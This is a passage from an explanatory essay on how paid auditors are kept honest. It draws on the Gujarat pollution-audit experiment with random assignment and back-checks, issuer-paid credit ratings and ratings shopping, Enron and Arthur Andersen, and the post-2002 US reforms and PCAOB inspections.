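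The scheme's rules included safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most fifteen plants a year, and the Board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But a plant could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

The low prices suggest that some auditors did little work. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly US$800), but plants that gave a figure said they paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. The Board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a formal review. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the Board did not follow them up, but lost the case. According to 3ie, a research funder that supported the study,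 neither the Board nor the auditors, industry or civil society felt the system was working.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers began with 633 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that seemed to need an audit. Just before the 2009 audit season, they randomly assigned half the plants in each region to new rules. They then removed plants that turned out to be exempt, using the same criteria for both groups, which left 233 plants under the new rules and 240 under the old ones. Most were textile factories. The new rules applied to the audits for 2009 and 2010.

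Plants under the new rules had to accept the auditor the researchers assigned them, so they could no longer shop around for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Every certified audit firm of the relevant class could volunteer, and more did than the researchers needed. The researchers gave each firm a random set of plants, with larger firms receiving more.

The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was the same whatever the report said. In 2009 it was 45,000 rupees per plant, nearly twice the usual price. An auditor who started taking measurements instead of making them up would still have earned less per plant than before, because measuring added about 26,000 rupees in costs and the fee had risen by only 21,000. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment does not show whether plants would have been willing to fund it.

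Staff from engineering colleges also repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that a back-check was possible, but the visits were unannounced. The colleges were certified to audit a more polluting class of plant, so they could not take these auditors' clients. This kind of check requires a measurement that a second team can repeat. That was not possible for the value of a grazing right, and it may not be possible for some AI findings.

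Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a pooled fund removed most of their financial reason to please the plant, which is the left side of the earlier inequality. Back-checks made a false reading more likely to be caught, but in 2009 the researchers announced no penalty for a reading that failed one.

In 2010 they added pay for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / s

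where s is the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 190 and s was 100, then d was −0.5. The auditor's overall score was the average of one score for water pollutants and another for air pollutants, and a score of zero meant no bias on average. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000. The formula had a weakness, since an auditor's overstatements and understatements could cancel each other out.

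### Readings just below the limit

In the last audit season of 2010, the colleges also made back-check visits to plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. The results were especially bad for suspended particulate matter (fine dust and droplets in chimney gases), which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported 93 per cent of readings as within the limit, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings were above it.

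The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. They placed 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that contained only 19 per cent of the back-checks. The back-checks would have clustered there too if plants had really been just complying, whether because they spent only as much on pollution control as they needed to or because industry had persuaded the government to set a limit most plants could barely meet.

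Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were inventing figures. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits said. Measuring a chimney's emissions properly is expensive, so an auditor could save money by writing down a figure slightly under the limit for clean and dirty plants alike. Such a figure kept the plant out of trouble and presumably attracted less attention than a very low one.

The table gives the share of readings within the legal limit in that season, calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

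| Readings within the limit | Old rules: auditor | Old rules: back-check | New rules: auditor | New rules: back-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Water | 81.1% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| Air | 89.7% | 58.6% | 69.7% | 73.1% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported compliance 28.8 percentage points more often than the back-checks found it. Under the new rules the gap was 5.4 points. The estimated effect is the difference between the two gaps:

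(66.9 − 61.5) − (84.5 − 55.7) = −23.4 percentage points

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. The remaining problem was mostly in the water readings. For air, the assigned auditors were slightly stricter than the back-checks.

A single mismatch does not prove that an auditor lied, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. Plants also knew the date of an audit and could run their filters properly that morning, which might explain some low readings. But plants under the new rules knew the dates too, and their auditors' figures were much closer to the back-checks.

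About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, and those plants could have differed from the rest. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble all the plants, the estimated effect fell from 23 to 19 percentage points, which is still large.

### The same firms under both sets of rules

The researchers could check whether the new rules had simply attracted more honest auditors, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in 2009 and fifteen in 2010. In the full set of audit reports, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at one that had hired it.

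In Gujarat, the same firms reported differently when the terms of their appointment changed, so their reports for plants that hired them were poor evidence of how honestly they could work. This is probably the study's most useful result for understanding enclosure, because John Hall's record does not show whether he judged differently for the lords, tithe owners and other proprietors who nominated him.

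The researchers also use the back-checks to control for real differences in pollution. The estimate for firms working on both sides still has the same sign, but with far fewer readings it is not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

### Less pollution, mostly from the worst plants

From April to July 2011, about six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at 408 of the plants. To estimate the effect, the researchers left out plants that were also receiving extra government inspections in a separate experiment. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance.

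The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The fall in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest fifth or so of the distribution, where plants could pollute much less and still exceed the limit.

The Board's penalties help to explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent. An accurate audit was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit. If the Board had never punished anyone, better audits would probably have done little for the rivers.

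The estimated average fall in pollution is sensitive to a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the high readings were genuine, because these plants had broken the limits before and other pollutants measured there were also far above average. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at US$1,300 per plant and the benefit at US$7,300, but warned that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

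### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all the parts together. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some to fail alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with back-checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but let plants bargain over fees, the fee might not have covered the cost of taking measurements. With higher pay but no checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures.

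The timing of accuracy pay gives a partial answer. In 2009 the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules fell from season to season, consistent with the plants cleaning up. When accuracy pay began at the start of 2010, reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend and to the other plants, then began falling again. At plants under the old rules, it stayed roughly flat in both years. The plants are unlikely to have become dirtier just as the pay formula changed, so the auditors had probably become more honest.

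This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers did not choose at random which plants' auditors would get accuracy pay. They also drew a new set of auditors that winter, and they had applied the formula to the 2009 readings to show auditors how it worked. An auditor who had just seen a bad score might have improved without the accuracy pay. The old-rules plants had no back-checks at that point, so the jump is in what auditors reported, and greater accuracy is only inferred.

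Back-checks may have improved accuracy on their own. Late in 2010, the colleges began checking readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked there became more accurate at other plants that had hired them, and they seem to have realised that those reports might be checked too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that back-checks can help even where the company still picks the auditor.

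The old system was also easy to improve on. The same reforms would remove fewer false reports where auditors already take most of their measurements. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

### New rules in Gujarat and across India

Gujarat adopted part of the package. Its regulator issued new guidelines in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that worked on the experiment. The guidelines require random assignment and a second check of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The announcement mentions the pooled fee only as part of the experiment and doesn't mention accuracy pay. If plants still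 pay their auditors directly, auditors could have a reason to please them, though a weaker one than before, because a lenient report no longer helps them win the next job.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) published national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August. Rule 13 requires each project's auditor to be chosen "by a random assignment method", provided the auditor has no conflict of interest. Rule 12 defines these conflicts much more broadly than the House of Commons did in 1801. It excludes the owner's employees, business partners and close relatives, anyone with a financial interest in the project, and anyone who would be auditing work that they or their firm had done for it.

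Other parts of the rules fit awkwardly with random assignment. Rule 3 allows auditors to take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project), and rule 12 also mentions tasks that the company assigns. Perhaps a company will request an audit and a random draw will then select the auditor, or perhaps the draw will apply only when the government orders the audit. The rules do not specify which, and rule 17 gives the central government the final say on what they mean.

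Rule 4 gives auditors the power to enter a site, take samples and obtain documents only when a government body has assigned them the project. A company that chooses its own auditor might therefore also be able to limit the scope of the audit.

The rules leave the audit fee and the method of payment to later guidelines. They don't require a central pool, back-checks or pay tied to accuracy, although a designated agency must monitor auditors' performance and the government can bar those who falsify data. If a government official's report conflicts with an auditor's, the official's prevails, subject to a senior officer's approval. This could expose a false audit, but only if an official has inspected the same plant. The rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique published by Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency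 and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

Putting the rules into practice has been slow. The ministry did not choose an agency to run the system until 18 March 2026, when it appointed the National Productivity Council, a government body, for five years, according to the Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. Draft guidelines on certifying auditors then appeared on the Council's website by mistake, and the Council told readers in a *Corrigendum* to disregard them until the ministry had approved a final version.

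*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (ANI news agency, 5 June 2026) reported that the government had introduced mandatory third-party audits for industry. The environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said that a complete process and rules were in place. But none of the nineteen rules of 2025 specifies which plants must have an audit or how often. Ten days before the report, the National Productivity Council (2026) had announced that application forms for would-be auditors would be available "soon".

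## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

The Gujarat experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. In the American credit rating market, one agency switched from charging investors to charging borrowers, while a rival that had already made the switch was rating the same bonds.

A company or government that borrows by selling bonds is called the issuer. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to default (fail to repay). Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB to BB and below. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps called notches. A better rating usually lets the issuer borrow at a lower interest rate.

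Today the issuer normally chooses the agency, supplies its own figures and pays the fee, and the agency publishes the rating. Investors have some influence over the choice. Many investment funds have rules requiring ratings from named agencies, historically S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the agencies' regulator (SEC, 2025). Such rules narrow the issuer's choice, but they also make it hard for a new agency to compete.

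John Moody sold the first securities ratings to investors in 1909, in a printed volume. No law or contract then required anyone to use them, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that the ratings moved bond yields, so investors evidently thought they contained new information. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

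### Two agencies, one bond

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four years between the switches. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. If S is S&P's rating and M is Moody's, the estimated effect of S&P's switch is

(S − M after July 1974) − (S − M before July 1974)

A recession or a change in the bond market would normally affect both ratings of a bond, so subtracting one rating from the other removes most of that effect.

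While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. In a summary of their paper, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million.

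The increase was limited to bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it expected a higher fee or because the issuer had weaker credit and more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised the ratings of other bonds too.

The study covers one switch by one agency half a century ago, and something else that affected only S&P in 1974 could have contributed to the result. It also can't show which rating was right. S&P may have been too strict when investors paid it, perhaps because issuers gave it less information.

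*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that a contract between agency and issuer should improve the flow of private information. It finds that when an agency that charged issuers rated companies more optimistically than one that did not, those companies went on to earn higher profits. Agencies also became relatively better and quicker at predicting default once issuers paid them.

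Both accounts could be partly true. An agency that learns more about its clients can rank them more accurately and still give all of them slightly generous grades. But better information is a weaker explanation for why the increase depended on the expected fee, unless the issuers who paid most also had the most to reveal.

### Shopping among honest agencies

An issuer can get a flattering rating through ratings shopping, even if no agency relaxes its standards. It asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion, hires the agency that gives the highest one, and leaves the other opinions unpublished.

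Suppose a bond deserves BBB. Each agency is honest but imprecise, and is equally likely to rate it BBB−, BBB or BBB+, whatever the others think. If the issuer asks one agency, the published rating will be right on average. If it asks three and publishes only the highest opinion, the results are:

| Published rating | When it happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| BBB+ | At least one agency says BBB+ | 19/27 (70%) |
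| BBB | Nobody says BBB+, and at least one says BBB | 7/27 (26%) |
| BBB− | All three say BBB− | 1/27 (4%) |

The average published rating is two-thirds of a notch too high (19/27 − 1/27). If the issuer asked only two agencies, the error would fall to four-ninths of a notch. If investors insisted on two ratings and the issuer published the best two of three, the average error would be a third of a notch.

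Someone who audited any of these agencies would find nothing wrong, because its published and unpublished opinions together are right on average. Landowners could have biased an enclosure in the same way, by consulting several honest commissioners and appointing the one whose views suited them.

An investor could correct for ratings shopping by taking two-thirds of a notch off the grade, but only if he knew how many agencies the issuer had approached. Making issuers disclose every opinion would solve this. In Cole and Cooley's theoretical model (*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*), issuer payment works efficiently if disclosure can be forced, but otherwise distorts what investors learn.

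Ratings shopping can also make the agencies less strict, because an agency earns very little if issuers never publish its opinions. The SEC staff cite research by John Griffin and two colleagues suggesting that agencies may depart from their own standards to match a more lenient competitor.

Chinese regulators began a campaign against inflated AAA ratings in March 2026. Caixin's *信用评级行业的结构性重塑* (2026), an opinion column on reforming the industry, reports that issuers have less room to switch agencies for a higher grade. At the end of March, about 32 per cent of China's 6,552 issuers of credit bonds were rated AAA, whereas fewer than 1 per cent of outstanding American corporate bonds were. Part of that gap may reflect different rating scales.

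### Mortgage securities before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold bonds backed by the repayments. They ranked the bonds so that losses hit the lower ones first, which allowed the top ones to get AAA ratings. Most buyers couldn't examine the loans themselves, so they depended heavily on the ratings.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. It called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". American insurance regulators lost enough confidence in ratings of mortgage securities that they developed a separate credit analysis, which they were still using in 2023.

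These figures show how badly the ratings failed, but not how much of the failure came from issuers paying for them. An agency with nothing to gain from high ratings would also have been wrong if its model ruled out a nationwide fall in house prices, or if lenders had given it false figures for borrowers' incomes.

The conflict of interest could still have made both problems worse, because an analyst who demanded better loan records risked losing the bank to a competitor. Moody's employees testified to Congress that after the company went public, it encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, said in 2010 that the threat of losing business had pushed the agency towards becoming "a captive facilitator of risk transfer". Their testimony is good evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show how many bonds would have received a lower grade without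 that pressure.

### The assignment plan in the Dodd-Frank Act

In May 2010 the Senate voted to take the choice of agency away from issuers. Under a plan often called the Franken Amendment, after Senator Al Franken, an independent board would pick the agency that gave each structured finance product its first rating. (Structured finance products are bonds backed by pools of loans or similar assets, including the mortgage securities.)

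The final Dodd-Frank Act, signed that July, kept the plan only as a possibility. Section 939F, printed in the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), gave the SEC two years to study the idea, including how to set fees and whether assignment raised constitutional problems. The SEC then had to act only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate" for the public interest or investors, so it could decide not to act. If it did act, it had to create a system that stopped the issuer, sponsor or underwriter from selecting the agency, and to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one.

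The SEC published its study on 18 December 2012, five months late. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the study examined an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on conflicts of interest, and other ways of paying agencies. That rule, 17g-5, already helped agencies that the issuer had not hired to see the information behind a structured product, so that they could publish their own ratings. The staff made no definitive recommendation and proposed a roundtable discussion.

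The study raised several objections to the Senate's plan. Issuers could still shop for ratings by hiring other agencies to supplement the assigned one. Some agencies might not apply to take part, and even if most did, the market might change little.

An issuer could still shop for a second, more flattering rating, but it could not hide the assigned one, and a wide gap between the two would warn investors. Participation is the more serious objection, because a board with few good agencies to choose from could assign a bond to one that was honest but inaccurate. Random assignment in Gujarat attracted enough auditors, but they also received a much higher fee.

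In 2014 the SEC adopted new conduct rules instead of an assignment system. No one who helps determine a rating may take part in sales or marketing, or be influenced by them. Agencies must provide information about the method and data behind each rating, but if the rating is unpublished, only its recipients get this information. If an analyst leaves for a job with an issuer, the agency may have to review whether the prospect of that job affected the rating.

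These rules partly separate the analyst from the fee, but the agency still earns it and the issuer still chooses the agency. The SEC cannot make up for this by checking the ratings themselves, because Congress has prohibited it from regulating their substance or the methods behind them. Its annual inspections therefore check whether an agency followed its own procedures, whereas in Gujarat a second team checked the auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney.

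Section 939F remains law, but issuers still choose their agencies. The SEC staff's January 2025 summary of the rules includes no assignment system, and payment by issuers is still the main business model. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, which runs to April 2026, lists no official study of assignment since 2012.

### Free ratings and a paying investor

Issuer payment helps small investors because anyone can see a published rating without buying a subscription. It also avoids a free-rider problem. When investors pay, one subscriber can pass a rating on to ten others, so the agency may earn too little to do thorough research. Cole and Cooley find that investor payment is efficient if agencies can overcome this problem, but produces too little information if they can't.

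Investors who pay for ratings also have a stake in the result. A fund that already holds a bond gains from an upgrade, while one that has bet against it gains from a downgrade. A fund about to buy new bonds may want a low rating, because the issuer would then have to offer a higher interest rate.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, concludes that issuer payment gives the stronger and less biased signal. It notes that even among mortgage securities in the crisis, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the bonds roughly correctly, but it is little evidence of whether the grades were too high. If 10 per cent of AAA bonds and 30 per cent of BBB bonds defaulted, the ranking would be correct, but people who bought AAA bonds for safety would still have lost a lot of money.

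Higher grades can bring an agency more business, though defenders also argue that no single fee is worth its reputation. In 2010 Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their scales for municipal bonds, which raised many grades without any change in the issuers' finances. Beatty, Gillette and colleagues (2019), in *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?*, found that the two agencies then earned higher fees and gained market share. This suggests that r_soft was higher than r_strict in this market, whatever the reason for the higher grades. The recalibration doesn't prove dishonesty, because it was public and may have corrected grades that were too low.

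### Private ratings and the insurers who want them

Private ratings, which agencies share only with the issuer or chosen investors, are the fastest-growing part of the business, and the client is now often an investor. Life insurers are major users because regulators let them hold less capital against better-rated bonds, so they want high grades just as much as issuers do. According to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026), an insurer with a $100 million bond rated BBB sets aside about $1.5 million, less than half of what it would need at BB+, two notches lower.

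Smaller agencies issue most ratings of private securities. Institutional Investor reports International Monetary Fund figures showing that the three largest agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from roughly 2,000 to about 7,000.

In June 2026, researchers at Columbia Business School found that privately rated bonds ran into credit trouble more often than public bonds with the same grade (Rosanes, *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*). They estimated that American life insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if the ratings reflected this extra risk. KBRA, one of the main issuers of private ratings, replied that the conclusions about inflated grades and undercapitalised insurers relied on assumptions that went beyond the data, according to Private Equity Wire. KBRA has an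 obvious interest in the answer, but outsiders can't easily settle the dispute while the ratings stay private.

The SEC limits how much an agency can depend on one client. An agency may not issue ratings requested by anyone who provided 10 per cent or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year, which caps V, the value of future work, relative to the agency's size. Egan-Jones asked for an exemption in late 2025 because an insurance company had ordered so many ratings that its fees would pass the limit. The SEC (2026) refused in March, partly because few people outside the client would see the ratings and be able to question them. In a 2022 settlement, the SEC had found that Egan-Jones wilfully broke the same rule, though the agency neither admitted nor denied the findings.

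Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*. That is about 128 per analyst, which leaves at most about two working days for each rating. The firm's founder, Sean Egan, defends the business and compares the firm to Tesla. In August 2026 the SEC rejected the firm's application to rate asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) said it had applied at clients' request.

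Insurance regulators have come closer to a back-check. In August 2024, according to KBRA, their national association gave its valuation office the power to review and challenge ratings that the office considers unreasonable measures of risk. The office could compare an agency's rating with its own view of the same bond, and the insurer would have no say in who did the checking. The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but the association has delayed it.

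## Financial audits of companies and of English councils

A company's auditor, like a rating agency, is usually paid by the organisation it judges. Each year the auditor examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly.

At listed American companies since 2002, a committee of the company's own board has chosen the auditor, and a public body has inspected some of the auditor's work. For nearly every English council, an outside body chooses the auditor and sets the fee. Some accounting networks, including Ernst & Young (EY) and Grant Thornton, work under both systems.

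### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, moved debts and losses into partnerships that it left out of its accounts. In November 2001 it admitted that some of these partnerships should have been included. The correction cut its reported 1999 profit of $893 million by $248 million, and Enron went bankrupt on 2 December.

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, was a former Andersen employee. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work.

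Enron's managers could influence Andersen without dismissing it, and they in effect removed one strict auditor. Carl Bass belonged to a group of Andersen specialists who advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions, and he objected to how Enron accounted for some of its partnerships. Andersen's partners in Houston overruled some of his advice. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron's work.

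Andersen as a whole had little reason to take this risk, because Enron's $52 million was well under 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, had built his career on that one client. In terms of the earlier inequality, V was very large for him, while most of L fell on colleagues who had never worked for Enron. A big firm's reputation is therefore weaker protection than it looks if one partner can put it at risk.

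Client pressure doesn't explain the whole failure. Andersen's chief executive told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had withheld information about one of the partnerships. An auditor that sold Enron no other services could also have missed that information.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents that autumn, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies in August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm, because the judge's instructions to the jury were flawed.

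### Selection by a committee of the board

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, made the board's audit committee directly responsible for appointing the auditor, setting its fee and overseeing its work (now section 10A(m) of the Securities Exchange Act). Committee members must be independent directors, who cannot accept consulting fees from the company or belong to its management. The company still pays the auditor, but it must provide whatever amount the committee decides is needed.

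Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by a former accounting professor. A Senate inquiry found that Andersen told the committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk, and that no member objected. The Act gave such committees more power but could not make their members ask difficult questions.

Committees did become more active. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors for a 2010 paper, and the auditors described committees as much more knowledgeable and powerful than before the Act. Many also said that management still strongly influenced the hiring and dismissal of the auditor. This is understandable, since the finance director works with the auditors every week, while the committee may meet a few times a year. The interviews are good evidence of how auditors saw their position, but they can't show how many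 audits had different results.

Board selection therefore gave auditors someone other than the managers to report to and made a dismissal like Bass's harder to arrange quietly. But the company still chose its auditor. Its directors have a duty to the company and its shareholders, so a supplier or pensioner who would suffer from its collapse has no more say in the appointment than a cottager had in choosing an enclosure commissioner.

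### Limits on consulting

Sarbanes-Oxley barred audit firms from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations and internal auditing. A firm that sells these may end up checking its own work. Audit firms can still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves.

The ban also made it harder for a client to reward a lenient auditor with other work. It did not cover audit fees, which made up almost half of what Enron paid Andersen.

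The evidence that consulting had damaged audits was weaker than the Enron case suggests. In a 2004 paper, William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that had to correct their accounts with similar ones that did not. Companies that bought computer systems or internal auditing from their auditor were not significantly more likely to need a correction. Those that paid their auditor more for tax advice were less likely to need one, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business from the tax work. Those that paid more for a miscellaneous group of other services were more likely to need one. But well-run companies may have chosen different services from badly run ones, and some bad accounts never come to light.

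### Rotating the partner or the firm

The Act also required the lead partner on an audit, and the partner who reviews it, to hand over after five years. Under this rule, Duncan could not have led Enron's audits indefinitely, but his successor would have come from the same firm, which would still have wanted to keep the client.

Studies of partner rotation have produced mixed results. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) used Chinese records of auditors' corrections to companies' draft accounts. They found that auditors made corrections more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The departing partner may have been correcting errors before a colleague saw the files. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) used the American audit inspector's data on partners who audited many listed companies. On average, they found no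 decline in audit quality over a partner's term and little benefit from the new partner's fresh look. Audit hours rose and fees fell when a new partner took over. The Chinese study measured auditors' corrections more directly, but the American study tested the rule that Congress passed.

Congress considered making companies change audit firms too, but ordered a study instead. In 2003 its General Accounting Office reported that nearly all the largest firms expected the first year with a new client to cost at least a fifth more than later years. The firms had an interest in keeping their clients, so their estimate needs some independent support.

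Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. In a 2015 paper, Mara Cameran and colleagues studied rules that let a firm serve for three terms of three years. They compared fees and working hours around a change with those in ordinary years. The outgoing firm charged about 7 per cent more than normal in its final year, with no sign that it worked less. The incoming firm worked about 17 per cent more hours but charged 16 per cent less, so it earned roughly 28 per cent less per hour (0.84 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 0.72). It made up for this with higher fees later. The quality of the companies' reported profits, judged by statistical signs of manipulation, was lower in the new firm's first three years than afterwards.

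An Italian auditor in its last year knew it could not be reappointed straight away, so it had little to gain from pleasing the client. If the hope of reappointment had been seriously corrupting audits, they should have visibly improved when a new firm replaced a long-serving one. Instead, new auditors seem to have needed several years to understand the business. This doesn't show that reappointment is harmless, because Italian companies still chose each new firm and could avoid firms known to be strict.

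### Inspection by the PCAOB

Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms instead, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies. Every year the PCAOB inspects the firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years.

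Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and decide whether it gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Part I.A of the inspection report lists the most serious findings, often called deficiencies. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) explains that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. Inspections differ from the back-checks in Gujarat because inspectors check the audit and do not prepare a second set of accounts.

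The PCAOB publishes its findings on individual audits without naming the clients, but it withholds criticism of a firm's general quality controls if the firm deals with it within twelve months. In March the PCAOB (2026) released more of an old report because a firm had missed that deadline. The rule gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but investors don't hear about fixed problems that may have affected earlier audits.

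Foreign auditors with American-listed clients offer one of the better tests of inspection, because some governments admitted the PCAOB's inspectors and others did not. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in a 2016 paper. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a company might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in companies' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably on these measures before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the accessible countries had better auditors all along. But governments decided on access for their own reasons, and other reforms in those countries could have contributed to the differences.

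In another study, Gipper, Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) tested whether investors noticed, using the fact that inspection reached American companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Share prices responded more strongly to surprises in company profits once the new system applied, as one would expect if investors trusted the figures more. This measures investors' trust in the figures rather than the figures' accuracy, although investors with money at stake have some reason to judge accuracy correctly.

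Inspection also drove some auditors away. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the market for listed clients between 2001 and 2008. On average these firms were worse than the ones that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might not survive. Some of the improvement after 2002 may have come from bad auditors leaving rather than ordinary ones working harder.

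The threat of inspection works only if firms can't tell which audits the inspectors will pick. KPMG hired several PCAOB employees who brought or leaked confidential lists of the KPMG audits due for inspection, and its staff reworked the files for some of those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB.

### The 2025 inspection results

Recent inspection results look remarkably good. The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency fell to 23 per cent in 2025 from 38 per cent in 2024, according to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. In 2023 it had been 46 per cent. For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value, Thomson Reuters gives the earlier figures:

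| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5 per cent in 2025, while the next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had 34 and 33 per cent. As Thomson Reuters points out, the PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so these rates do not describe audits in general. They can also change from year to year because inspectors pick easier cases.

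George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for twelve years, doubts that audits improved this much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds that chance alone produced the fall in the Big Four's rate at 1 in 14,000. The trend since 2022 would have led to a rate of about 17 per cent. He noticed that the PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC for a review, and Kramer suspects that one of these bodies removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. He admits that this is speculation, since the process is confidential by law.

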